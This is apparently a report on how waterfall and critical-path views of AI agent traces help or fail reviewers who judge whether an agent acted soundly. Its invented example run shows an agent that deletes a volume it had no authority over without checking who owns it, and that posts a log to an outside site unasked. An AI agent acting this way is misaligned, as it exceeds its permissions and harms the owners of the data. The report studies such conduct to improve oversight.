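# Waterfall and flame-graph views of AI agent runs, and what they show about the soundness of the agent's decisions

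## Agent runs, traces and sound decisions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model chooses a step and calls a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a payment, which the surrounding software runs. The software returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. An agent run is one attempt at a task, made up of a sequence of model calls and tool calls. Some runs have a few steps and others have thousands, so people who want to know what an agent did often look at a display of the run before reading the full text.

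Many of these displays draw each step as a bar whose width is the time the step took. Engineers developed this kind of display to find out why a web request was slow. But a reviewer, meaning a person who inspects a run to decide whether the agent acted acceptably, wants to know whether the agent had permission, had good grounds for acting, and checked the situation first. How much the bars can help with this depends partly on what the software records.

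### What the software records

The basic record is the span, which describes one step of a run. It contains a name, start and end times, a pointer to the parent step and any data the programmer attaches. All the spans of one run, linked parent to child, form a trace. The open-source project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for these records, and coding assistants such as VS Code Copilot can export their activity in those formats.

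Each span also has a status, which is easy to misread. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the default value, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error. "Error" means that something went wrong, and "Ok" means that a developer explicitly marked the span as successful. So a tool call that deletes the wrong file will normally have the same status as one that deletes the right file.

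The project also has naming rules for AI agents. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span named `invoke_agent` can represent the whole run, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The table lists the main fields of the `chat` and `execute_tool` spans, taken from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* as of April 2026. The table's token counts measure how much text the model read and wrote; a token is a word or a piece of one.

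| | Span for a model call | Span for a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Operation and model, such as `chat gpt-4` | `execute_tool` and the name of the tool |
| Required, at least where it applies | Operation, provider, model requested, conversation ID, type of error | Operation, type of error |
| Recommended | Input and output token counts, the reason the model stopped, settings such as temperature | Tool name, tool type, description, ID of the call |
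| Only if the operator opts in | System instructions, messages sent to the model, messages it returned, definitions of the available tools | Arguments passed to the tool, result it returned |

The bottom row holds most of what a reviewer would want to read. OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default because prompts and outputs are often large and may contain private data. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, the document recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. This is a reasonable way to handle customers' data, but a trace with default settings can show that an agent called a deletion tool at 14:03 and that the call took a fifth of a second, without showing what was deleted.

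These rules are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A newer list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes a count of the tokens a model used for reasoning, which shows how much reasoning there was but not its content. The list also has fields for an evaluator's score and explanation, but a person or another program has to do the evaluation first. It has no standard field for who authorised an action, though a programmer could add one.

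### A picture made for slow requests

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an introduction to tracing AI systems, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The question is whether the model was slow, a tool was slow, or something retried in a loop. Google's engineers were asking much the same question about web search well over a decade earlier.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system Google built to trace requests across its many services. One search could go out to hundreds of query servers and to separate systems for advertisements, spelling and images, involving thousands of machines. An engineer who saw that the search was slow might not know which service was responsible. Dapper attached an identifier to the request, passed it from server to server, recorded a span for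 each call, and assembled the spans into a tree. Its trace view drew the levels of the tree as nested coloured rectangles under a shared timeline, and split each call into time spent inside a server and time spent on the network. Google's advertisement-review team estimated that Dapper had helped it improve its latency figures by two orders of magnitude.

Dapper was used for more than measuring speed. The same team found queries going to the master copy of a database when a replica, which took fewer resources to query, would have done. Google also used traces to monitor whether applications met its rules on authentication and encryption. So a trace can support a check on conduct if it records the relevant fact, which here was the destination of a query or the setting of a security protocol. An engineer or a program could read that fact regardless of how long the call took.

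Two of Dapper's design choices suit agents badly. To protect privacy, the system did not log payload data, meaning the content of the calls. It also kept only a sample of traces, about one in 1,024 in the first production version. Sigelman and colleagues defended heavy sampling by arguing that any notable pattern in a busy service will turn up thousands of times. This is a good argument when the problem is slowness, but an agent may wipe a customer's records only once, and such a sparse sample would almost certainly miss it.

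In *See it to Believe it?* (2022), Davidson and Mace follow this display, usually called the waterfall or swimlane view, from the timelines of an earlier system named Magpie, through Dapper, to Facebook's Canopy and the open-source tool Jaeger. It shows one trace on a time axis, with one bar per span and each bar's width proportional to the span's duration. Every tracing tool they know of bases its display on Dapper's. They also surveyed 1,274 papers on computer systems and found 98 that presented a tool whose complex output a person has to interpret. Only 17% of those 98 gave reasons for the way they presented the output.

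For *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation*, Davidson, Wall and Mace (2023) asked six practitioners at two large internet companies what they used the display for. All six had at least five years' experience of tracing. In the second of two rounds of interviews, the researchers watched them work with their own tools. Participants most often used traces to find the service behind an incident, and so the right team to call, but made little use of them to locate the fault in the code. They also used traces to study behaviour across many requests at once, plan capacity, work out which services call which, and test a hunch by opening a single trace. Judging whether a choice was right was not among these five main uses, as one would expect, because a server that passes on a request makes no choices of that sort.

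The participants relied heavily on their sense of what was normal. The timings in one trace were of little use to them unless they knew whether they were slower or faster than usual. Newcomers lack the knowledge experienced engineers have of what is usual, and the tools gave little help.

Davidson and colleagues then compared 14 tracing tools, the two used at the companies and 12 others. All 14 used the waterfall view for single traces. Five offered a full alternative to it, and only one clearly let users search inside a trace by anything other than service name. Despite the view's popularity, they write, "there is no known rigorous justification" for its design. They mean that evidence is missing, not that the view fails, and the experts they studied used it in their daily work and got results. But the study covered only six people at two companies, and only web services, so it gives no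 reason to assume that a display that helps an engineer find a slow server will also help a reviewer find an agent's bad decision.

### What makes a decision sound

A decision by an agent is sound when it meets three conditions:

1. **Authority.** Someone entitled to permit the choice did so, either in so many words or as a plain part of the task.
2. **Evidence.** What the agent had in front of it at the time supported the choice.
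3. **Checks.** The agent first made the checks that the stakes required.

The last condition is stricter when more could go wrong. An agent needs no inquiry before it removes a temporary file it created a minute ago. It does need one before a consequential action, meaning one whose effects are large or hard to undo, however much time or money the action took. An agent skipped a check if it didn't perform a verification that the situation required.

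Whether a decision is sound doesn't depend on how it turns out. If an agent changes the structure of a live database without making a backup, the decision is reckless even if the change works. A sound decision can also turn out badly. For example, an agent might consult the right register, find a disk marked as unused, delete it with permission, and learn afterwards that the register was wrong.

Agents sometimes reach good results through poor processes. *AgentLens* (2026) graded 1,136 runs in which coding agents had produced a passing solution, and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky" because the process was weak. That share depends on how the grading scheme defines a weak process. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, compared a grade for the final reply alone with a stricter grade that also covered the agent's actions and the state it left behind. The reply-only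 grade overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems. These schemes grade process quality, which overlaps with soundness but is not the same, because an agent could follow a tidy procedure without having permission for what it did.

Some graders check whether evidence supports what the agent did. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the instructions to an AI grader include the rule that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". The listed faults include passing a tool an argument that appears nowhere in the task or in anything the agent had seen, and telling the customer something that no observation supports. A reviewer can look for both by comparing what the agent did with what it had read. This is more reliable than trusting the agent's own account, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match the process that produced its answer (*GroundEval*,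 2026).

Efficiency is separate from soundness. An agent that fetches the same price list four times, then confirms the terms and places an order within its budget, has wasted effort but decided soundly. An unusual route does not prove that a decision was bad either. *AgentLens* found successful runs that looked unlike the usual solutions but were still efficient and valid.

The speed of a decision also doesn't show whether it was sound. Suppose a bank has told its agent to block a card immediately whenever a particular fraud signal appears. If the agent blocks the card half a second after the signal, its decision is sound, and deliberating for ten minutes would make it worse.

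### An example run

In this invented run, a team asks an agent to free disk space on a staging server, where the team tests changes before they reach real users. A volume is a unit of disk storage, and volumes that belong to other systems may be visible from a server.

| Step | Kind | Start (s) | End (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Plan the work | Model | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2. List the volumes | Tool | 12.0 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
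| 3. Wrongly infer that a volume belongs to staging | Model | 12.8 | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| 4. Delete the volume | Tool | 21.8 | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| 5. Run tests | Tool | 22.0 | 172.0 | 150.0 |
| 6. Post a log to an outside site | Tool | 22.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |
| 7. Read the test log | Model | 172.0 | 192.0 | 20.0 |
| 8. Write the final report | Model | 192.0 | 200.0 | 8.0 |

The run takes 200 seconds from start to finish. The step durations add up to 201.5 seconds because the agent posted the log while the tests were running. The agent never looked up who uses the volume, which would have taken 0.5 seconds, so that step is not in the table.

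The deletion fails on all three counts. The team gave permission to clear space on staging, but the volume belonged to something else. The list from step 2 showed that the volume existed but not whose it was, so the agent was guessing. It then took an action that is hard to undo, without doing a look-up that would have taken half a second. The decision would have been just as unsound if the volume had turned out to be abandoned, though nobody would have complained. Posting the log is a simpler case, since nothing in the task allowed the agent to send data outside the company.

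With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the span for step 4 would hold the name of the deletion tool, start and end times 0.2 seconds apart, and no error. The software would not have recorded the tool's arguments, which would include the volume's name, or the model's messages, which would include the mistaken inference. With content capture switched on, a reviewer could open step 3, read any inference the model had written down, and compare it with the list from step 2. The look-up would have no span under either setting.

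## The waterfall view: bars as wide as the time they took

In a waterfall view, each span's bar begins where the step began and stops where it stopped, so its width follows from one rule:

bar width = (duration of the step ÷ duration of the whole run) × width of the screen area

The documentation for assistant-ui's *Trace waterfall*, a ready-made component for chat applications, gives this rule and a matching one for position, which places the bar's left edge at its start time divided by the total. On a display 1,000 pixels wide, each second of the example run takes up 5 pixels.

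| Step | Duration (s) | Width (pixels) | Width if the run includes a one-hour wait (pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run tests | 150.0 | 750 | 39.5 |
| Read the test log | 20.0 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Plan the work | 12.0 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Wrongly infer that the volume belongs to staging | 9.0 | 45 | 2.4 |
| Write the final report | 8.0 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Post a log to an outside site | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| List the volumes | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
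| Delete the volume | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Look up who uses the volume (never done) | none | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person's approval | 3,600.0 | not in this run | 947 |

The tests fill three quarters of the screen, and the deletion is one pixel wide, 109 pixels from the left edge. The look-up the agent skipped has no row. If the agent had done it, the bar would have been only 2.5 pixels wide, so a reviewer skimming the widths could barely tell this careless run from a careful one.

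The last column shows the run if the software had held the agent for an hour before the final report, until a person approved it. The run now lasts 3,800 seconds, and every other bar shrinks to a nineteenth of its former width. The deletion's bar is a twentieth of a pixel wide, too narrow for any screen to show. Such waits are ordinary. *Responsive Timeline* (Kabardin, 2026), an announcement for the tracing tool Langfuse, includes a twenty-minute wait on a human in its sketch of a typical large run. The approval bar would also be just as wide if the person had been away for 59 minutes of the hour.

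A bar's width therefore depends on how long the rest of the run took as well as its own step. If the tests had taken 10 seconds instead of 150, the run would have lasted a minute and the deletion's bar would have been more than three times as wide.

Some viewers set a minimum width so that short steps don't vanish. In assistant-ui's component, no bar is narrower than 1.5% of the row, which is 15 pixels here. This makes the deletion visible, but it also draws the listing and the posting at exactly the same size, so a reviewer can't tell a dangerous step from a trivial one by its width. In the version with the hour's wait, every bar except the approval and the tests would be 15 pixels wide.

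### What else is on the screen, and what needs a click

A bar's indentation and colour also carry information. The timeline in *Agent Graph & Path*, from the open-source search and monitoring project OpenSearch, lists spans in chronological order and indents each one by depth, so a reader can see which step called which. It colours chat model calls orange, tool calls purple and agents blue. In these colours, the example run has four orange bars and four purple ones, and the deletion is the same purple as the harmless listing.

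Other tools use colour differently. assistant-ui colours bars by status, with red for a failed step and a neutral tone for a completed one, so the deletion would be neutral. *Aggregated and Color-coded Latency and Costs on Traces* (Marc, 2024) describes an optional rule in Langfuse that colours a span yellow when it accounts for at least half of the run's total time or cost, and red from 75% upwards. In the example run, the tests take exactly 75% of the time and turn red, while the other seven steps stay uncoloured. If the hour's wait is included, the tests fall to 4% and lose their colour too.

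Red can mean a slow, expensive or failed step, and in OpenSearch's timeline it means a retrieval step, where the agent fetches documents. None of these meanings indicates that an action was risky. Error markers don't identify risky actions either. OpenSearch's graph view puts a red "ERR" badge on spans with an error status, and Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, designed its Agent Timeline to let users go straight to failed steps. The deletion succeeded, so neither feature would lead users to it.

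Row names could help a reviewer more than any of this. A row labelled `execute_tool delete_volume` would alarm a reviewer at any width. But an agent that does everything through one shell tool would produce rows with the same name for listing a disk and wiping it. Viewers also shorten or drop names when space is short. OpenSearch's graph cuts them at 37 characters. The timeline in Laminar, an open-source tracing tool, shows a bar's name and duration only if they fit, so a one-pixel bar has neither.

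Long runs make this worse. Kabardin writes that a run that had twelve spans last year has six hundred today. In August 2026, Langfuse released a view that fits the whole run on one screen and lets the user zoom in as on a map. On a panel 900 pixels high, 600 rows get a pixel and a half each, which is too little for text, so the zoomed-out view shows coloured lines without names. Users can zoom in to bring the names back, or hover over the left edge to see them briefly.

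A reviewer usually has to click on a step to see its content, meaning the arguments, the result and the model's written reasoning. In Honeycomb's *Trace Waterfall*, details of the selected span appear in a sidebar. Weights & Biases' *Navigate the Weave Trace view*, the guide to another tracing tool, describes a separate panel that shows the inputs and outputs once the user selects a step. assistant-ui's component has no field for arguments or results. In the example run, a reviewer would need to open and compare the 45-pixel inference and the 4-pixel listing, but could not tell this from the bars.

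### What the makers say it is for

Companies that build these tools openly present the waterfall as a way to analyze timing. *AgentGraph is Live*, from LayerLens, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, calls the company's waterfall "optimized for latency diagnosis" and describes a separate table of events, with the full content of each step, as "most useful for correctness review". Arize (2025) introduced the timeline in its Phoenix tool as a way to "easily spot timing bottlenecks". Traceloop's *Which tool helps pinpoint exactly which step in an LLM chain* says users can see which bar is "disproportionately long". OpenSearch recommends its timeline for finding bottlenecks and seeing which operations ran in parallel, and a second OpenSearch guide, *Trace Visualization*, lists the timeline as best for detailed timing analysis. HoneyHive's documentation tells users to look for long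 bars, gaps, overlaps, and steps that run one after another but could run at once.

Several of these companies offer another view for reading what the agent did. LangChain presented the waterfall in its tracing tool, LangSmith, in *Waterfall graphs to spot latency bottlenecks in LangSmith*, and its current documentation directs users first to a view called Trajectory.

| Tool | Recommended use of the time-based view | Where the user reads the content |
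|---|---|---|
| LayerLens | Finding the slowest step | Events table, with the full content of each step |
| LangSmith, by LangChain | Finding bottlenecks, telling parallel from sequential steps | Trajectory view, which lays out the run as a conversation |
| Laminar | Latency, overlaps, gaps and long steps | Transcript view, with the model's reasoning above each tool call |
| Weave, by Weights & Biases | Performance over time | Panel with the input and output of the selected step |

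Weave calls its time-based view a "flame graph", but its horizontal axis is time, so in this report's terms it is a flame chart of a single run.

According to LangChain, the Trajectory view, though designed for reading, collapses the model's reasoning by default and groups tool calls made together into a single row until the user expands it.

Mayerhofer (2024), announcing Langfuse's first version of the view in *Trace Timeline View*, claims that it shows latency bottlenecks and parallelism and also helps users "understand multi-step reasoning in deeply nested chains". Nesting does show the order in which an agent planned, called tools and planned again, but users have to read the text to judge whether any of those plans made sense.

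Laminar's *Agent traces aren't backend traces. Stop reading them like they are* (2026) argues against starting with latency, and blames that approach for much of the frustration people feel with a trace of two thousand spans. Laminar thinks the usual question is why the agent called a particular tool, and that the answer is in the model's reasoning just before the call. Laminar has an interest in this conclusion because it is promoting its own transcript view. It still keeps a strip of coloured bars above the transcript, because bars show at a glance whether three sub-agents ran at the same time or one after another, which steps failed, and where an unexplained gap occurred.

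All this is evidence of what the makers intended. People use tools in ways the makers didn't intend, so this evidence doesn't settle whether a reviewer could judge an agent from a waterfall.

### The case against trusting the widths

The worry about using a waterfall for oversight rests on three premises:

1. Reviewers look first, and most, at the widest bars.
2. A bar's width shows how long the step took and nothing else.
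3. How long a step took doesn't show how much it matters to whether the agent acted acceptably.

If all three are true, the display steers a reviewer's attention by something that has little to do with the reviewer's question.

A bar's width shows only duration, almost by definition, because the formula for width contains nothing else. Minimum widths are an exception, but they add no information about risk.

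In the example run, the longest steps aren't the most important. The three faulty steps (the wrong inference, the deletion and the posting) together take up 53.5 pixels, about a fourteenth of the width of the tests, which did no harm. Because the run is invented, it shows that duration and importance can differ, but can't show how often they do. Sometimes a long duration does indicate a problem. An agent stuck in a loop of retries fills the screen with bars, and a reviewer should look at them.

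Experiments give mixed evidence on whether wide bars draw the eye. None of the experiments below used a trace viewer, so applying their results to agent runs is an extrapolation.

### What draws the eye in a chart

Most of the classic research measured how accurately people read charts rather than what they notice. In 1984 Cleveland and McGill had people judge values from simple charts. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a critique of the research tradition that followed, summarises their ranking: position along a common axis was the most accurate, then position along axes that don't line up, then length, angle and area, with colour last. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (2025) reports that judgements of position were 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as those of length.

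Readers can compare waterfall bars only by length, because each bar starts where its step began. In an ordinary bar chart, all the bars start from the same line, so readers can also compare the positions of their ends. *Du Bois Wrapped Bar Chart* (2020) reports that Cleveland and McGill's subjects also did worse at comparing two bars as the space between them grew, and in a long trace the two bars that matter may be hundreds of rows apart. The waterfall therefore isn't an especially precise way to read durations, which is a good reason for tools such as HoneyHive to print the duration beside each bar.

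*Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) is a better guide to noticing. Lee, Park and colleagues tested both accuracy and noticing in the same 105 people, recruited online. To measure accuracy, they showed a single mark and asked for its value. To measure noticing, they showed 20 marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. When the difference was in size, the odd mark was at 75% of the possible range and the others at 25%, or the reverse.

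Length was among the best for accuracy but only moderate for noticing, where it ranked fifth even with area left out. Area ranked first for noticing, at about 92% correct, although people read its values poorly. Hue (colour in the everyday sense, such as red or green) was close behind area for noticing.

It isn't clear which of these results applies to a waterfall. Its bars all have the same height, so a bar that is ten times longer also has ten times the area. The difference between 750 pixels and 1 is also far greater than any in the experiment. However, Lee and colleagues told people in advance which feature to watch and made all the other marks identical. They regard their detection rates as an upper bound and expect lower rates in a dense, varied display. A trace with hundreds of bars of different lengths and colours is such a display. Each person also did only three trials per feature.

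*Size Matters* (Proulx, 2010) provides the most direct evidence that a long bar attracts attention even when its length is irrelevant. Fourteen people looked for a bar tilted to the right among bars tilted to the left. One bar in every display was 50% longer than the rest, and Proulx told the participants that its length didn't indicate where the target was. They still found the target faster when it was the long bar, taking 629 milliseconds compared with 668 when it was not.

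A second experiment with eight people made the search harder, and the effect grew. Each additional bar on the screen added 17 milliseconds to the search when the target was the long bar and 54 when it wasn't. With nine bars, people missed 5.0% of targets that weren't the long bar and 1.3% of those that were. The groups were small, and a few dozen milliseconds don't matter to someone who spends ten minutes on a trace. The misses matter more, because a reviewer who overlooks a step may never return to it.

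Researchers disagree about how far people can resist this pull. According to *The Attentional Capture Debate*, no one ever disputed that people can ignore a conspicuous distractor when they search item by item, as when looking for one letter among others. A reviewer reading a trace row by row searches this way. But the standard demonstration used an oddly coloured item, and size may be harder to ignore. *On the role of top-down and bottom-up guidance in conjunction search* notes that an item of unusual size still affects performance in slow searches where an odd colour typically doesn't.

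Proulx also allows that people in these experiments may look for whatever stands out as a general strategy, rather than involuntarily. If so, a reviewer who had learned that conspicuous bars are usually harmless might be able to drop the strategy.

Text also draws attention away from the bars. *An Analysis of Text Functions in Information Visualization* (2025) reports from earlier work that people look at titles, labels and axes within the first three seconds, typically before the data. In *Chartist*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a computer model of how people read charts and compared it with 183 recordings of people's eye movements over horizontal bar charts, the closest thing in this research to a waterfall. The people had to find a value, an item that met a condition, or the largest or smallest item. Depending on the task, 40% to 48% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests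 on one spot) landed on the axes and 32% to 42% on the bars.

That counts against the idea that reviewers simply look at the widest bar and keep looking at it. In a waterfall with readable labels, a reviewer has a fair chance of reading the name of a deletion tool early. The chance is much smaller in a zoomed-out view that shows only coloured bars.

Where people look also depends on what they are looking for. In *Task Matters When Scanning Data Visualizations* (2020), Matzen, Divis and colleagues showed 30 people 32 scatterplots for up to ten seconds each. For half of the plots, people had to describe the overall trend, and for the other half, the outliers, which were two or four points far from the trend. When asked about outliers, people looked at them far more and made the short, frequent fixations typical of searching.

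They nonetheless missed at least one outlier in 200 of 398 trials. Forgetting may explain some of the misses, because they gave their descriptions after the plot had disappeared. But they knew what to look for, and the outliers were at least four standard deviations from the trend. A reviewer told to find unauthorised actions has a harder job, because the bar for an unauthorised action looks like any other.

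Knowledge may matter more than the picture or the instructions. *Decision making with visualizations* describes an experiment by Hegarty and colleagues with weather maps that emphasised either temperature or pressure. The emphasised feature drew people's eyes but didn't affect how well they did the task until they had been taught to interpret it. After training, they did better when the map emphasised the relevant feature. So a reviewer who knows what a deletion tool can do might find the thin bar despite its size.

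The experiments support a weaker premise than the original one. Wide bars probably get more than their share of attention at first glance, especially when labels are missing and the reviewer has no particular question. With readable names, a definite question and some experience, this effect shrinks by an amount these studies didn't measure. The effect is still enough to make the waterfall a poor place to start a review of conduct. A patient reviewer can still open every span in an eight-step run, but few people will open all the spans in a run with six hundred, so what stands out has more influence on which ones they choose.

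### An older claim that points the other way

Anand, Stolet and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Aggregate-Driven Trace Visualizations for Performance Debugging* that existing methods of analysing traces concentrated on correctness problems, not performance problems, in single requests. If waterfalls were already better suited to correctness than to speed, that would seem to undermine the argument above.

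Their reasoning about speed is sound, because a request is slow only compared with others and a waterfall shows just one. The engineers whom Davidson and colleagues later interviewed also had difficulty judging from a single waterfall whether a request was slow.

Anand and colleagues built TraVista, which adds a small histogram to each step in the waterfall, which they call a Gantt chart. The histogram shows how long that kind of step took across all recorded requests and where the current one falls. In their worked example, a request to publish a post on a test social network was slow. The histograms showed an unusually long write to the user's timeline, which was caused by a delay in a cache. They describe a plan to test TraVista with users but report no such test.

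"Correctness" had a narrow meaning in that paper. It covered finding out which services a request had called, diagnosing requests that went wrong, and tracking down errors. These are ways to check whether a system properly carried out a program that somebody had already written. The deletion in the example run is correct by that standard, because the agent called the deletion tool, and the tool deleted the volume it was told to delete and reported no error. A web server follows its code, so nobody has to ask whether it should have made a call, as they do with an agent. The claim in the TraVista paper and the case against trusting the widths can therefore both be true.

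The older claim does show where a waterfall can help a reviewer of agents. Knowing which services a request called is useful for judging conduct as well as for debugging. If the row for step 6 names a tool that uploads files, a reviewer who knows the task was to free disk space has a reason to examine that step. A plain list of steps would work just as well here, because the reviewer only needs the tool's name.

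TraVista also shows how unusual events are, regardless of how long they took. It draws the events recorded within a step as vertical lines, black if they are rare for that kind of step and white if they are common. If an agent that hardly ever deletes volumes deleted one, the line would be black even if the deletion took only a fifth of a second, provided that the software logged it as an event. A rare action isn't necessarily wrong, and an agent that deleted the wrong volume every day would get a white line. But a reviewer has more reason to look at an unusual action than at a long one.

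## Critical-path highlighting: the chain of steps that sets the total time

A waterfall shows every step of a run, but the reader has to work out which ones held it up. Some tools automatically mark those steps as the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines how long the whole run takes. The tracing tool Jaeger does this by default, according to its *Frontend/UI Configuration*.

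The term "critical path" comes from project management. Eaton, Stewart and colleagues explain Google's use of it with an example in *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing*. A component computes for 5 milliseconds, waits 20 for a second component, computes for another 8, then waits 2 for a third. All four steps are on the critical path, which takes 35 milliseconds. If the component calls the other two at the same time, the total falls to 33. The 2-millisecond call is no longer on the path, because the component would be waiting for the slower one anyway.

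Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2022), in *CRISP*, give a formal definition. Tasks are the points of a graph, dependencies are the arrows between them, and each task has a weight, here its duration. The critical path is a path from start to finish with the largest total weight:

T = the maximum, over all paths from start to finish, of the sum of the durations on the path

The length of the critical path, T, is also the time the whole run takes. The total work, or the sum of all step durations, is larger than T whenever steps overlap. To make the run faster, engineers have to shorten a step on the critical path.

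### How CRISP finds the path

CRISP is a tool Uber built to analyse its roughly 4,000 services. A trace doesn't record what each parent span was waiting for, so CRISP infers the dependencies from the start and end times:

1. Split each parent span wherever one of its children starts or ends. CRISP treats a child's start as the moment the parent launched it, and its end as the moment the parent got the result.
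2. Pick the child that finished last and put it on the path.
3. Repeat the procedure inside that child, so that its own children take their share of its time.
4. Go back to the parent and find the child that finished most recently before the chosen one began. Ignore any that overlapped with the chosen one. Repeat until no children are left.
5. Assign any time that no chosen child accounts for to the parent itself.

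In the worked example by Zhang and colleagues, span A calls B, X and D, and B calls C. CRISP builds the path backwards, starting with D because it finished last. B comes next because it finished before D began, and C joins the path because it takes up part of B's time. CRISP leaves out X because it ended while B was still running. In chronological order, the path goes from A to B to C, back through B to A, then to D and back to A.

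*CRISP* (Chabbi, Zhang and Ramanathan, 2021), an earlier blog post about the tool, describes this as replaying the trace backwards. It also distinguishes a step's inclusive time, which includes time spent in the steps it called, from its exclusive time, which doesn't. If a step takes 100 milliseconds and spends 80 of them waiting for another step on the path, its exclusive time is 20 milliseconds.

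The procedure assumes that when one step ends before another begins, the later step was waiting for the earlier one. In *Critical path tracing shows the wrong critical path for async script*, magicmark (2024) reported a case where this is false, in a script that started two jobs at once. One job made a 0.1-second request, paused for 0.1 seconds, and then made a 0.3-second request. The other made a single 0.2-second request. Jaeger highlighted the 0.2-second request because it ended just as the 0.3-second request began, although removing it would have saved no time. Another participant in the discussion replied that the method is always a heuristic, because OpenTelemetry's data doesn't fully record what caused what.

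A highlighted line from a look-up to a deletion shows only that the look-up came first, so a reviewer can't conclude from it that the agent used what it had looked up.

Clock skew causes another problem. Each machine timestamps spans with its own clock, and the clocks disagree slightly. Suppose a parent calls B, C and D one after another, but the recorded times make each call appear to start just before the previous one ended. The procedure adds D to the critical path, skips C because it seems to overlap with D, adds B, and attributes C's time to the parent. More than half of Uber's traces contained overlaps like this, with a median of 204 microseconds and a maximum of 1,696.

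CRISP therefore tolerates an overlap of up to a millisecond, provided that no other child starts or ends within it. It also trims a child that seems to start before its parent or end after it. Rarely, a child falls wholly outside its parent's time range, and CRISP drops that child and everything beneath it. These corrections removed less than 5% of the total time, a small loss for a study of latency, but in a review of an agent's conduct, a dropped step could be the one that caused the harm. These timing mismatches don't arise when all of an agent's spans come from one computer, but they can when its sub-agents run on different machines.

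### Slack, and the path of the example run

A step's slack is how much longer it could take without delaying the finish. It equals the total time T minus the length of the longest chain through that step, so a step on the critical path has zero slack.

*LatenSeer* (Zhang, Isaacs and colleagues, 2023) estimated slack from traces and then tested the estimates on a demonstration social network. One service had at least 2.3 milliseconds of slack. Slowing it by 2 milliseconds barely changed total response times, but slowing it by 5 milliseconds moved it onto the critical path, and the requests it handled took longer.

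In the example run, the final report finished last. From there, the procedure works backwards to the reading of the test log and then to the tests. It skips the agent's post to the outside site, because that ended while the tests were running, and continues to the deletion, the inference, the listing and the plan.

| Step | Share of the critical path | Slack (s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plan the work | 6.0% | 0 |
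| List the volumes | 0.4% | 0 |
| Wrongly infer that the volume belongs to staging | 4.5% | 0 |
| Delete the volume | 0.1% | 0 |
| Run tests | 75.0% | 0 |
| Post a log to an outside site | none | 148.5 |
| Read the test log | 10.0% | 0 |
| Write the final report | 4.0% | 0 |

The longest chain through the post takes 51.5 seconds, 148.5 less than the run, so the post could have taken a hundred times as long without delaying anything. By this measure it is the least important step in the run, even though nobody had authorised it. Cutting the tests to one second would have put the post on the critical path without making it any more or less acceptable.

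The highlighting doesn't help much with the deletion either. The deletion is one of seven steps on the path, and it adds the least to the total time.

The agent needed the listing before it could do the missing look-up, and it should have waited for the answer before deleting anything. Adding the half-second look-up between those steps would therefore lengthen the critical path from 200 to 200.5 seconds, making the safer run worse by that measure. Even if the agent had then left the volume alone and saved the 0.2 seconds of the deletion, the run would have taken 200.3 seconds.

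A half-second delay is acceptable, but some checks take much longer. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that using extra model calls to verify a single output could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing it without verification. Their system therefore lets later steps run while verification continues in the background, and redoes them if the verifier changes the output substantially. This reduced the time taken by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each verifier.

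That works well for steps the software can redo, but redoing a step wouldn't bring back a deleted volume. In the example run, the software could instead look up the owner of every listed volume during the model's nine-second inference, and block the deletion until the lookups finished. The run would still take 200 seconds with this check.

### When a check appears as a cost

Uber's own use of CRISP shows what engineers do with checks that slow a request down. The company's `createOrder` service handles requests for rides, food and package deliveries. It had become slow, with 5% of requests taking about six seconds or more. The development team ran CRISP on 100,000 traces and viewed the merged paths as a flame graph. Zhang and colleagues list several findings, including these:

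| Work on the path | Share of median latency | Proposed change |
|---|---:|---|
| Decide how risky the order is | About 68% | Reuse stored fraud scores more often, and run the fraud score and the payment hold at the same time |
| Confirm that the quoted fare is still valid | About 5% | Let trusted apps do this on the user's device |
| Find the benefits the customer is entitled to | About 5% | Read them from a cache, not the database |

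The first two rows are checks. The risk decision covers fraud and whether the customer has enough money, which Uber tests by placing a hold on the payment. In the longer term, the team wanted to make the hold asynchronous so that the request wouldn't have to wait for it.

All of these proposals keep the checks, but some weaken them. A stored fraud score may be out of date. With an asynchronous hold, Uber would accept some orders before it knew whether the customer could pay. That may be a reasonable risk for a taxi ride, because Uber can still cancel the order. But a check on the deletion in the example run would be useless if its result arrived after the deletion.

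The team treated fare validation more carefully. A trusted app would check the fare itself and fall back on the server if the fare had expired, while untrusted apps would still go through full validation on the server. The engineers made this distinction because they knew which apps they could trust, not because of the 5% figure. The flame graph alone would have given them just as good a reason to relax the check for every app.

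A latency view shows checks only as added time because it doesn't measure the fraud they prevent. That time does matter, and *LatenSeer* notes that Google, Amazon and Akamai all saw significant drops in traffic or revenue after delays grew by a tenth of a second or more. But an engineer whose only goal was to shorten the example run would leave out the look-up, just as the agent did.

CRISP also discards the order of events when it merges repeated calls, because Uber's analysis doesn't use it. A reviewer needs that order to tell whether a check came before the action it was supposed to protect.

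### The path that sets the time and the chain behind a mistake

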